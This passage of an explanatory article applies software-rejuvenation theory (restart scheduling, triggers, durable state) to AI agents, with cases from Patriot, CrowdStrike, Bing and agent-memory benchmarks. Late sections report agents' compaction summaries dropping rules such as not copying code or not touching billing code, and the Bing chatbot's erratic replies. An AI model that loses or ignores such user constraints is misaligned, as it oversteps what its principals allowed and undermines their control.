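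If the hazard rate rises steadily within the failure-probable state, there is provably exactly one best time to wait before restarting. The best wait is zero if the risk is already high enough on entry, infinite if the risk never becomes high enough, and finite in between. If the hazard rate falls, the all-or-nothing rule applies again, and the best choice is to restart either immediately or never. The age-replacement formula is the special case in which the program is failure-probable from the start and downtime is zero.

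In one set of examples, a failure also costs 20 times as much as a planned restart, the robust state lasts 240 time units on average, and k is 2. If the program fails an average of 480 units after becoming failure-probable, the best wait before a restart is about 30 units. If that average is 2,640 units, the best wait is about 485 units, and the cost per unit of time falls from 0.587 to 0.311.

Their second model adds a cleanup after every repair, because a repaired system often needs a restart as well. The cleanup lengthens recovery from a failure, which slightly shortens the best wait before a planned restart. The length of the repair has a larger effect. As it grows from 2 to 11 times the length of a planned restart, the best wait in this model drops from 356 units to 94.

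All these schedules depend on a rising hazard rate. Bao, Sun and Trivedi (2005) proved that memory leaks produce one in *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation*. In their model, which connects lost resources to the failure rate, the rate increases as leaks accumulate but settles to a constant if there are none. An operator who has confirmed a leak therefore has good reason to expect aging, even without having seen many crashes.

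Nobody has an equivalent proof for AI agents. The closest candidate for an equivalent of a software leak is self-conditioning, but it didn't appear in the thinking models tested for it. Whether an agent has an aging mechanism has to be established for each model and type of work.

### Restarting a job that is stuck

A billing server is meant to run indefinitely, so its operator wants to delay the next failure, whereas a download or a search is meant to finish. In *Analysis of Restart Mechanisms in Software Systems*, Van Moorsel and Wolter (2006) studied time-outs for tasks whose expected remaining time does not always shrink as they run. Their examples include web downloads and randomised algorithms, which make some choices by chance.

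Suppose a job takes 1 hour half the time and 100 hours otherwise, and each attempt is independent. The mean is 50.5 hours. An attempt that hasn't finished after an hour needs another 99, while a new attempt would take 50.5 on average even if it were never interrupted. Restarting the job whenever an attempt reaches one hour without finishing lowers the mean to 2 hours, because each attempt has an even chance of success and the job therefore needs two attempts on average.

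More generally, let S(t) be the chance that an attempt is still unfinished after t hours, and let r be the time lost in each restart. With a cut-off at t, the mean time to finish is

M(t) = [∫₀ᵗ S(u) du + r S(t)] / [1 − S(t)]

In the example, the restart time r is zero, the integral up to one hour is 1 and S(1) is 0.5, so the mean is 2 hours. If restarting took half an hour, the mean would be 2.5 hours. A cut-off that is too late does less damage than one that is too early. The job never finishes with a 59-minute cut-off, whereas a two-hour cut-off raises the mean only to 3 hours.

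Cut-offs help most when completion times are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long runs are common enough to dominate the mean. The longer an attempt at such a job has run, the less likely it is to finish in the next minute. A Weibull shape parameter below 1 is therefore a reason to restart when the distribution is fitted to completion times, but a reason not to when it is fitted to failure times.

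The operator often doesn't know the distribution. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies cut-offs to programs that search at random for a robot's path, relies on a strategy that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published in 1993 for this case. The attempts last 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in units of time. Whenever two attempts of one length have failed, the next is twice as long. If the best possible strategy takes time O on average, this one takes at most a constant multiple of O log O. Luby and colleagues also proved that no strategy can have a better guarantee, apart from the constant, unless it uses information about the distribution.

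Not knowing when to restart can still add noticeable time. In the example, the sequence takes about 2.2 hours on average if its basic unit is an hour. If the unit is a minute, it takes about 13 hours, because the strategy spends more than six hours on shorter attempts before it makes one that lasts a full hour. The 13-hour average is still only about a quarter of the original mean.

These results hold only if each new attempt is independent of the last. A randomised search meets this condition because it takes a different path each time. Suppose instead that half of the jobs always take 1 hour and the other half always take 100. A log of completion times would look the same as before, but with a one-hour cut-off the 100-hour jobs would never finish. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to run the same job more than once.

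An agent's tasks probably involve some failures that a restart can fix and some that it can't. An agent that has misread an error message may well succeed on a second try, but one that can't solve the problem will get stuck again. If the operator doesn't know which kind of failure has occurred, a cut-off that lengthens after repeated failures, as in the Luby sequence, offers some protection.

Restarting a long job also discards its progress unless a checkpoint has saved it. Garg, Huang and colleagues, in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, therefore analysed the two techniques together. Checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys, while rejuvenation makes failure less likely. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in both planned restarts and crashes, so they don't automatically strengthen the case for scheduled restarts.

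### Does a fresh agent start out more likely to fail?

A 2026 argument against fresh agents rests on the falling hazard rate. If an agent is most likely to fail early in a task, each new instance returns to the riskiest period. With k = 0.7, an agent that completes half of all tasks that would take a person 40 hours completes a 160-hour plan in one piece 16% of the time. If the plan is divided into ten 16-hour pieces, each given to a fresh agent, each piece succeeds 69% of the time. All ten succeed only 2.6% of the time, so dividing the work appears to make success six times less likely.

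The calculation is correct if k describes what happens to an agent during a run, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same k on its own.

In the earlier half-and-half mixture, with constant hazard rates of 0.5 and 0.05 an hour, one agent working straight through completes 31% of ten-hour plans. If a fresh agent takes over every hour, the completion rate is still 31%, because each plan's hazard rate is the same for a new agent as for an old one. Someone who knew only that agents complete an average of 78% of one-hour tasks would raise that to the tenth power and predict that hourly restarts reduce the completion rate to 8%. This predicted loss comes from treating the ten pieces as independent, when they all belong to the same plan and are equally hard.

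The argument also leaves out checking between the pieces. Even if the curve is accurate, an operator who can recognise a failed piece can repeat that piece alone. Each 16-hour piece then needs about 1.4 attempts, so the whole plan takes about 230 hours of work, again measured by how long a person would need. If the operator instead repeats the undivided plan until it succeeds, and discovers each failure only at the end, it takes about six attempts and 1,000 hours. Dividing the plan therefore takes about a quarter of the work, provided that each piece has a dependable check and the pieces fit together afterwards.

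Fresh agents may still have a disadvantage. If an agent has spent an hour learning how a large program is organised, its replacement has to learn this again and could make mistakes while doing so. The METR data can't show how large this effect is. Measuring it would take an experiment that randomly assigns sessions, at a given point, either to continue or to hand over to a fresh instance.

### What an operator has to measure

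Dohi and colleagues need five averages to calculate their schedule: the time the program spends in the robust state, the length of a repair, the length of a planned restart, and the hourly cost of each. They also need the distribution of failure times, which is the hardest to obtain, so they devised a way to estimate the best schedule directly from recorded failures, without assuming a Weibull or any other specific distribution.

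In a test of the method on simulated data with very strong aging (k = 4), the estimated cost became accurate after about 20 failures, but the estimated schedule kept changing until there were about 50. Weaker aging would probably require more data, because the rise in the failure rate would be harder to distinguish from chance. An agent's operator may not be able to record 50 failures on one kind of work before a new model with different weaknesses replaces the old one.

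Their estimate also requires every recorded run to end in failure, but scheduled restarts stop runs before they fail. At the best interval in the k = 2 example, about 95% of cycles end in a planned restart, so for those cycles the operator learns only that the program had not failed yet. Statistical methods for incomplete lifetimes can use such runs, but not to determine what happens beyond the restart age. To find that out, an operator has to let some sessions run longer, preferably on work where a failure does little harm.

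Workload may be a better measure of a system's age than hours. A busy machine may age more in a day than an idle one does in a week. Vaidyanathan and Trivedi (2005), in *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation*, collected workload and resource data from Unix systems and sorted the workload into a few typical states. They measured how fast each resource ran down in each state, estimated when it would run out, and derived a restart schedule from the results. For an agent, the number of steps taken or the amount of text in the context is probably a better measure than time, since a session waiting an hour for a test to finish adds almost nothing to its context.

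The losses from a planned reset and from a failure should be counted with the same care. A planned reset takes time and tokens to write a handoff and read it back, and it loses any useful knowledge the handoff leaves out. A failure loses work, may cause damage outside the session, and spoils everything built on the mistake before someone notices it. The work built on the mistake can be the largest loss, because an agent that has made a mistake usually keeps working, whereas a crashed server stops.

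To set a cut-off for stuck jobs, an operator instead needs to know how long repeated attempts at the same job take and how much time each restart wastes. Okamura and Dohi (2016), in *Analysis of Optimal Restart Policies for Software Systems*, extended Van Moorsel and Wolter's results to more general conditions and developed a statistical method for estimating the best policy from such data. For agents, these data are easier to collect than failure times, at least for tasks with an automatic test, because the operator can run a task many times from the same starting point and record when each attempt passes.

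## What should trigger a restart?

Engineers use four triggers for restarts: the time since the last restart, the amount of work done since then, a measured symptom such as memory use, and a natural pause in the work. Time and work are easy to measure, but they indicate the program's condition only indirectly. A symptom is more direct evidence but can raise false alarms. Restarting during a pause interrupts little work, though a pause is no sign that the program needs a restart. All four triggers have equivalents for AI agents, but good symptoms are hard to find because an agent in a bad state usually writes as fluently as one in a good state.

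### Elapsed time

A time limit works well when the damage grows at a steady rate and someone has worked out how much the program can tolerate. The Patriot battery at Dhahran met only the first condition. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. Its clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, but a tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. Because the computer had only 24 bits for the conversion, it lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth it counted.

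| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Tracking error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The tracking error is how far the computer misplaced the area where the radar would look for the missile next. After a battery had been running for about 20 hours, the missile fell outside that area and the battery lost it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

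The Army had the data to set a limit on run time two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, it received Israeli recordings in which the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses a target when the shift reaches 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit is 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation because they presumed that no crew would run a battery for so long. Its designers had meant it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned crews that very long run times could throw off the targeting, but did not say how many hours were too many. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

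A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds. Rebooting three times a day would have kept the tracking error to about 55 metres and put the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day, or 0.3% of the time. *Proactive management of software aging* (Castelli, Harper and colleagues, 2001) suggests that the crews ignored advice to restart every eight hours, but GAO mentions no such advice.

Microsoft's *Recycling Conditions Wizard Page* recommends restarting an application on the IIS web server at an interval shorter than the time it has taken to fail, so an operator who doesn't know that time has to guess the interval.

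### Work done

Running time is a poor trigger for a restart when the load varies. In the earlier leak example, the server's 3 spare gigabytes last for about 3 million damaged records, whether those arrive in three days or three weeks. If one record in a hundred is damaged, restarting the server after every 150 million records limits the leak to about half the spare memory.

Web servers offer limits of this kind. The Apache manual page *mpm_common* describes a setting that ends a worker process after a chosen number of connections, which caps the memory it can leak. The *Settings* reference for Gunicorn, a server for Python web applications, describes a similar limit on requests as "a simple method to help limit the damage of memory leaks". Both settings default to zero, which means no limit, so they protect only sites whose operators have set them.

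The counter has to count whatever causes the degradation. According to an older Apache manual, when a browser sends several requests over one connection, only the first counts towards the limit, so a worker might serve a hundred requests and record one. A limit can also be too low. *Setting the MaxRequestsPerChild Directive*, written for users of mod_perl, warns that very frequent restarts lose part of the speed that mod_perl gives websites by keeping Perl programs loaded in memory.

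Even a well-chosen count fails if the wear per unit of work changes. Suppose a faulty telephone exchange raises the share of damaged records to three in a hundred. The server then runs out of memory after 100 million records, before it reaches the 150 million that would trigger a restart.

### Why fleets stagger their restarts

When identical workers share the load evenly and have the same request limit, they all restart at about the same time. Suppose eight workers each handle one request a second, with a limit of 1,000 requests, and a restart takes ten seconds. About every 17 minutes, all eight go down together and the site stops responding. Gunicorn's remedy is to add a random number, called jitter, to each worker's limit. With a jitter of up to 200 requests, the restarts spread over about 200 seconds, with an average of 0.4 workers down at a time.

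Heroku, a company that runs customers' programs in containers, restarts each container after 24 hours plus a random delay of up to 216 minutes. A new release or a changed setting also restarts the containers and resets the timer, so a team that releases new code every day never reaches the scheduled restart. By September 2025, Heroku also offered customers on its newer platform an experimental option to turn off the daily restart.

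IIS can restart a worker after a set time, after a number of requests, at a given memory use or at a fixed hour of the day. As Microsoft's *Periodic Restart Settings for Application Pool Recycling* shows, only the time limit is on by default, at 29 hours. *Why is the IIS default app pool recycle set to 1740 minutes?*, a blog post whose author asked the developers, reports that one of them, Wade Hilmo, picked 29 because it is the smallest prime number above 24. Each restart comes five hours later in the day than the one before, and it takes 29 days for the pattern to repeat. (It doesn't need to be a prime. An interval of 25 hours would also visit every hour of the day before repeating.)

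The 29-hour interval keeps restarts from always falling in the busiest hour, though some will. It doesn't separate two servers that started together, because both timers run out at the same moment. The post advises operators who know their traffic to restart at a fixed quiet hour, such as 4 a.m., and to stagger the restarts if they run several applications.

### Predicting when a resource will run out

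Measuring memory directly catches the faster leak that the record counter missed. The simplest rule is to restart a process when it passes a fixed limit. Castelli and colleagues wanted to give IBM's customers more notice, so they built a monitor that estimates when a resource will run out. It has been available on IBM's xSeries servers since the end of 2000. The operator chooses how far ahead it should look, for example three days, and the monitor then works as follows:

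1. It samples resources such as free memory, open files and disk space, and uses the readings from the most recent third of that period, here one day.
2. It replaces each small group of readings, say five, with their median, which removes momentary spikes.
3. It fits six kinds of curve: a straight line, a line with one bend, a line with two bends, and the same three fitted to the logarithm of the data. One of its two selection rules gives recent readings more weight and accepts an extra parameter only if that reduces the error by about 10%.
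4. It extends the chosen curve over the next three days. If any resource would cross its limit in that time, it requests a restart or alerts the operator.

A shorter forecast period delays the restart but leaves the monitor with less data. The leaking server lasts about three and a half days, so a monitor that forecasts three days ahead would request a restart as soon as it had its first day of data. One that forecasts 12 hours ahead would wait until about the third day, but it would rely on only four hours of readings. On a weekday morning, when use is climbing anyway, four hours of readings from a healthy server can look like a leak.

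In *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues sampled a group of Unix workstations every 15 minutes for about 53 days. Some resources followed daily and weekly cycles, so to find the underlying trend they compared each reading only with readings from the same point in other cycles, and took the median of the slopes between them.

Their records also contain a kind of failure that monitoring a machine's own resources may not reveal. Four of the 12 outages they analysed were on one workstation, and each of these came within six hours after a particular file server went down, so the warning signs were probably on the file server.

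### What prediction saves, and what false alarms cost

The IBM monitor's reported effect on downtime comes from a mathematical model of a server cluster, not from customer measurements. In the model, a machine becomes prone to failure after 240 hours on average and fails after another 720. A planned restart takes 10 minutes, and repairing a failed machine takes 30. The predictor detects 90% of the machines that become failure-prone.

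| Cluster | Restarts on a timer, at the best interval | Restarts on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Can lose one machine | About 25% less downtime | About 60% less downtime |
| Can lose two machines | 95 to 98% less | 85% less |

In the second row, the timer does better. Its best interval is about an hour, which is practical because the cluster can survive losing one machine while another restarts. The timer eventually restarts every machine, whereas in the model a machine that the predictor misses stays at risk until it fails. Castelli and colleagues caution that in a cluster this reliable, faults outside the model would probably dominate.

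The model leaves out false alarms, which its developers expected to have little effect on availability. On a single machine, false alarms can cancel the benefit of prediction altogether. With the same averages of 240 and 720 hours, a machine with no planned restarts fails every 960 hours on average. If a failure does as much harm as 20 planned restarts, that is equivalent to 5 planned restarts per 240 hours. A perfect predictor lowers this to 1. If the predictor checks every hour and 1% of its checks on a healthy machine give a false alarm, it adds 2.4 needless restarts, for a total of 3.4. At 2%, the total is 5.8, which is worse than having no predictor.

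Monitoring can itself do harm. In the Gulf, US commanders had portable recorders for their Patriots but decided not to use them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used theirs, which is how the Army learned of the drift. IBM's monitor also had an aging problem because the Windows system call it used to read memory counters leaked memory, so the engineers had to make the monitor restartable.

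### Waiting for a pause

The shortest natural pause for a restart is between two requests. After a restart signal, a Gunicorn worker has 30 seconds by default to finish its current requests before the server kills it. On a larger scale, IBM's monitor lets the operator rule out certain days and require a check that another machine is free to take over the load. If none is free, the monitor postpones the restart to the next opportunity.

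A pause in activity is a weak trigger by itself. IIS shuts a worker down after 20 minutes without traffic, even if it was healthy, and the next visitor may wait a few seconds while a new one loads. The busiest programs also tend to degrade fastest, yet they pause least. It is probably better to set two limits on running time, work done or memory use. The program restarts at its first pause after passing the lower limit, or immediately if it reaches the higher one.

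### The same triggers for agents

| Trigger | For an agent | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Hours since the session began | Work where outside facts change while the agent waits | A session that fills its context in minutes |
| Work done | Turns, tool calls, or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | Trouble that grows with the length of the context | A bad mistake early in a short session |
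| Symptom | The same action repeated with the same result; a failed recall check | Work where something outside the session holds the right answer | Errors that the check doesn't cover |
| Natural pause | A finished task, or a passed test with the work saved | Jobs that divide into clear pieces | A long piece that goes wrong in the middle |

The end of a task is a good time for a reset because the handoff is shortest then. Automatic compaction normally starts when the context is nearly full, but the model's accuracy may have fallen long before that, or not at all.

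Repeated actions don't always mean that an agent is stuck. An agent that runs the same failing command five times may be stuck, but one that checks five times whether a long test has finished is doing its job. A harness can tell many of these cases apart by recording whether the agent is waiting for something still running.

In a recall check, the harness prompts the agent for something the harness already has on record, such as a standing instruction or the number of files changed so far. The main weakness is that the agent can pass the check while another ability is failing. In Serval's ledger experiment, the model would have passed every check on its counter even as it got worse at spotting duplicate codes.

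Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of failing when nothing is wrong, a session with 200 checks has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two failures in a row lowers that to about 2%, but only if the failures are independent. They may not be, because a healthy agent that fails a badly worded question once will probably fail it again.

### Bing's turn limit

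In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Digital Trends (2023) links the limits to the "unhinged responses" the chatbot produced in its first public weeks. The session limit cleared the context. The daily limit can't have served that purpose, since each new session already started clean. It presumably just reduced the chances for something to go wrong.

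Microsoft supported its five-turn limit with figures on how few users it would interrupt. Most people found their answer within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The post gives no error rate by turn, so the figures don't show how many turns it took for the model to become unreliable.

The limit of five lasted only days. Microsoft had raised it to 8 by 8 March, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reports that it rose to 10 the same day. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, attributed the increase to engineering progress on quality. By 25 March, users had 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

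A threshold that quadruples in about five weeks applies only to one version of one product. Anthropic's context resets similarly became unnecessary after a change of model. An operator who copies a turn limit from another product, or keeps an old one after changing the model, has no particular reason to expect it to fit.

### Why the agent should not be the only judge

Memory use is a useful symptom because it differs between a healthy server and a leaking one, and because the operating system measures it. Fluency differs much less between good and bad states, so it is a poor guide to which state an agent is in. A model can write clear, confident text from a false premise as easily as from a true one. Serval's model, for example, kept counting in perfect order from a wrong number.

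An agent can't reliably report its own condition, because its answer comes from the context that may be at fault. If it has wrongly concluded that the database is read-only, it will probably report that as the obstacle. Similarly, the Patriot's computer would have produced the same wrong time if it had repeated its calculation with the same 24 bits, and it took recordings from an external device to reveal the drift. An agent can also think it has a problem when it doesn't, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with its context anxiety, whereas the harness can count the tokens exactly.

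Better evidence comes from outside the session: the harness's records, an automatic test, or a second model that checks the work without access to the first model's context.

The agent's own report is still worth collecting if it can only add a reason to restart. Restarting an agent that reports it has lost track leads at worst to one unnecessary reset. The outside checks should still decide whether to restart an agent that reports no problems, especially if an attacker may have written part of its context.

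## What should survive a restart?

Engineers try to keep anything that must outlast a restart in a separate store built to protect it, so the operator can stop the running program at any moment. But the new process reloads whatever is in the store, including any errors. An AI agent's store consists mostly of its notes and files. Experiments published in 2026 found that agents lose facts and rules they still need, while false beliefs can stay in their notes through repeated resets.

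### Stateless services

Around 2011, developers at Heroku published *The Twelve-Factor App*, a set of rules for building web applications. One rule requires processes to be stateless. A process may use its memory and disk as scratch space while it handles a request, but it must store anything it will need later in a separate service, usually a database. Another rule requires processes to be disposable, so that the platform can start or stop them at short notice and a crash does no lasting harm.

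Suppose an online shop's web server keeps each customer's basket in its own memory. Every request from a customer then has to reach the same server, and a restart empties the baskets. If the baskets are in a database instead, any server can handle any request, and the operator can restart servers as often as needed without customers noticing. The baskets still need protecting, but that is now done by a database whose developers have spent years making it survive crashes.

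### Crash-only software

Huang and colleagues defined rejuvenation as a graceful stop followed by a restart. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed dropping the graceful stop. A program has to recover from crashes caused by power cuts and bugs anyway, so a separate shutdown procedure is extra code that also takes time to run. Candea and Fox timed both kinds of restart. Red Hat Linux took 104 seconds to restart cleanly and 75 after a crash, Windows XP took 61 and 48, and the JBoss application server took 47 and 39.

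A crash-only program has one way to stop, which is to crash, and one way to start, which is to recover. This is safe only if the program follows some strict rules:

- All important durable state is in dedicated stores, and the stores can themselves survive a crash.
- Components have firm boundaries, so that one can fail without corrupting another.
- Every call between components has a time limit. A component that gets no answer treats the other as failed.
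- Components hold resources on a lease, which runs out unless they renew it. A dead component therefore can't hold a lock for ever.
- Every request states whether it is safe to repeat, so that a caller knows whether it can try again after a crash.

### Restarting one component

An operator can restart part of a program once its important state is stored outside it. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested this in *Microreboot* on an online auction site that they had rebuilt with a crash-only design. The site kept bids and accounts in a database and the details of each user's visit in a separate session store. The site's logic consisted of small components that the server could destroy and recreate one at a time.

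Restarting a single component usually took about half a second. A group of linked data components that had to restart together took 0.8 seconds, the whole auction application took 7.7 seconds, and the server process took 19 seconds. In a 40-minute test under load, the researchers injected three faults and recovered from each one. Restarting the server process caused an average of 3,917 failed requests per fault, compared with 78 when only the faulty components were restarted, a reduction of 98%.

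Operators can also tolerate more false alarms when each restart loses few requests. At these rates, if 49 out of 50 alarms were false, restarting a component for every alarm would lose about as many requests as restarting the whole process once for the real failure.

The nearest equivalent for agents is a harness that splits a job among subagents, each with its own context, and resets only the one that has gone wrong. It would need the same separation, with the plan and finished work stored outside any one subagent.

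When the researchers injected faults that wrote wrong values into the database, restarting components got the service running again, but someone still had to correct the data by hand.

### When the fault is in the store

A restart does not fix a failure if it reloads the cause, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs inside the core of Windows and reads its detection rules from files on disk. That morning the company sent out a new rule file that required 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. The software read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Because the software loads early in startup, it read the same file after a reboot and crashed Windows again.

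CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. The usual repair was to start each machine in a safe mode that didn't load CrowdStrike's software, then delete the file, often by hand. Rebooting fixed some machines, though Microsoft mentioned customers who needed as many as 15 attempts. It worked when a machine downloaded the corrected file before crashing, so this repair also depended on changing what was on the disk.

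Undamaged data can also cause failures, because a new version of the program may read it differently. Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used distributed systems for *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). About two thirds happened because two versions made incompatible assumptions about the format or meaning of data they exchanged through storage or messages. Going back to the old version may not help, because the new one may already have rewritten some data in a format the old one can't read.

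### What agents forget between sessions

An agent's notes have no fixed format, and a language model often selects what goes into them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how such memories hold up over many sessions. This aging differs from the decline within a session because each conversation ends and only the stored memory carries over. Another reset would therefore not fix the aging.

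The researchers generated long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant in six settings, such as research, household planning and software. They planted facts in the first eight sessions, added similar facts about other people, and changed some of the values as time went on. At ten points between session 8 and session 50 they asked questions with known answers, which a program scored without the help of a language model. They measured four kinds of loss:

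- **Compression** is the share of planted facts that are no longer in memory at session 50.
- **Interference** is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory, as similar entries crowd them out.
- **Revision** is the share of changed values for which the agent gives an outdated version.
- **Maintenance** is the extra share of stored facts that disappears after a different model takes over the upkeep of the memory at session 30, compared with the same run without the change.

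The tests covered ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs. The table gives the losses for one of the stronger models, gpt-6-luna, averaged over 18 histories. In the maintenance column, the older and weaker gpt-4o-mini takes over from it.

| Memory system | How it works | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps the raw text and searches it | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0 |
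| HippoRAG 2 | Keeps the raw text and searches it | 0% | 27% | 59% | 0 |
| Self-managed | Puts the model's own notes in the prompt | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18 points |
| Summarize | Puts a running summary in the prompt | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24 points |
| Consolidating | Puts a regularly rewritten memory in the prompt | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1 point |
| A-Mem | Turns sessions into stored items and searches them | 0% | 36% | 74% | 0 |
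| MemoryOS | Same | 0% | 22% | 85% | 0 |
| LightMem | Same | 1% | 23% | 52% | 0 |
| SimpleMem | Same | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0 |
| Mem0 | Same | 8% | 18% | 35% | 1 point |

Most systems that keep everything lose few facts, but they often return an old value or somebody else's. The Consolidating memory nearly always has the latest value of anything that changes, and by session 50 it has lost almost every fact that never changed. (It loses nothing more when the model changes because there is hardly anything left to lose.)

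Zhu and colleagues conclude that no memory system is best on all four measures. This is strictly true, but the trade-off nearly disappears in one of their results. When Claude Haiku 5.5 kept its own notes, it lost 1% of its facts to compression, 3% to interference, 4% to revision and none to maintenance. With gpt-4o-mini, the same kind of memory lost 76% to compression. Whether an agent can look after its own notes therefore depends heavily on the model, and an operator can't assume that a result from an older model holds for a newer one.

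The strongest models also did well without a memory system. With the whole history in context, gpt-6-luna answered 94% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, and Haiku 5.5 answered 97%. But that history was only about 122,000 tokens long, which many current models can read at once. Further tests ran to 200 sessions and about 444,000 tokens. As a value changed more often, gpt-6-luna could still give the current one, but its accuracy on how many versions there had been fell to nearly zero, even with the full history. Ordinary software can count the versions exactly, so a harness doesn't need to rely on the model for this.

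All these figures are probably optimistic. A direct question identifies the fact the agent needs, whereas a user is more likely to ask for an email to "my gym" and expect the agent to remember which gym that is. Accuracy fell when the researchers rephrased their questions as tasks like this. Most of the wrong replies still looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of them.

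### Changing the model that keeps the notes

The maintenance test resembles the upgrade failures in distributed systems, except that the same model read the memory and answered the questions throughout. The test therefore shows how a new model changes old notes when it rewrites them, but not whether it misreads them.

Stores that hold separate items barely changed, since the new model mostly added entries and left the old ones alone. Memories that the model regularly rewrote moved towards the level the new model reached by itself. When gpt-4o-mini took over self-managed notes from gpt-6-luna, 18 percentage points more of the stored facts were gone by session 50 than in the run without a change. When gpt-6-luna took over from gpt-4o-mini, 21 points fewer were gone. The results varied widely between histories, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, but an average effect of this size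 over 18 histories is unlikely to be chance.

A newer model can also lose more stored facts than an older one. With the Consolidating memory, Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of its facts and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. When Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the loss rose by 64 points. An operator who upgrades the model behind such a memory could lose most of it without seeing an error message. A copy of the memory from before the upgrade would at least make the loss reversible.

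### A false belief that outlasts the reset

AgingBench plants true facts and counts how many an agent loses. An MIT experiment shows the opposite problem, in which an agent writes down something false and keeps it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding agents with no assigned task in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there.

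Every hour, the harness reset the agent's session and restored the island to its starting state. Only the agent's workspace carried over, including a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent had written. Five minutes before each reset, the harness messaged the agent to update its memory files. The next session began with the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each event in its context.

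The researchers first tried compaction. They found that after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into loops of doing nothing, and that hourly resets helped. They give no figures. Anthropic had already dropped resets for coding work two models earlier. Agents with no task to finish may run out of things to do sooner, and a fresh start may help with that even if the model has no trouble with long contexts.

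The notes were useful. The researchers gave the 13 experienced agents, and 13 others with empty memory files, an hour for each of four set tasks. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, and the newcomers got 3.5. Eight of the experienced agents and two of the newcomers built more than two five-block towers, which requires knowing that the rock produces new blocks when it hits something hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two.

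But some experienced agents did worse than newcomers. One had written in its files that the command for placing blocks was unreliable for stacking and that throwing them was better. This was wrong, and the agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group. The researchers compared five one-hour runs with this belief in its files and five with it deleted, and the agent built significantly taller towers without it.

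Another agent recorded as "verified" that jumping gave almost no lift, and added a note not to waste time climbing. It never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours, although all the other agents learned to jump onto them. Each hourly reset cleared its context and then reloaded the false belief, along with the note that kept the agent from testing it. Agents could sometimes correct themselves. One had recorded as fact that the rock couldn't be placed, but it happened to try again from a different height and succeeded.

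Even a true note can make an agent do worse. A third agent had a note that throwing a block in mid-jump sent it much higher. Without the note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point, but it got more objects up there in an hour, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

The agents rarely deleted anything, and both files grew steadily through the 30 hours. The event log's growth means little, because the instructions forbade deleting old entries. The knowledge file's growth is more informative, because the instructions told the agents to correct a disproved belief at once and to reorganise the file as it grew. But the correction rule could not have helped the agent that had given up jumping, because a belief must be tested before it can be disproved.

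These memory edits cover three agents that the researchers selected, so the results show that a false note can do harm but not how often it does.

### Rules that drop out of the summary

Compaction also determines what survives, and it seems to preserve rules least well. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. To prevent cheating, the task description told the agents not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. After each compaction, these rules survived only if the agent had included them in its own summary.

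On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules. By the tenth compaction about two were missing, because each new summary was based on an earlier one and nothing put a lost rule back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The models dropped these rules even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

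The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rules. An agent can also tell from the files on disk what it is building, whereas an instruction not to touch the billing code may exist only in the conversation. An earlier paper by Salle and colleagues, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), found that far fewer of users' constraints survived, only about 17%, though most of the models it tested were open-weight ones with smaller contexts.

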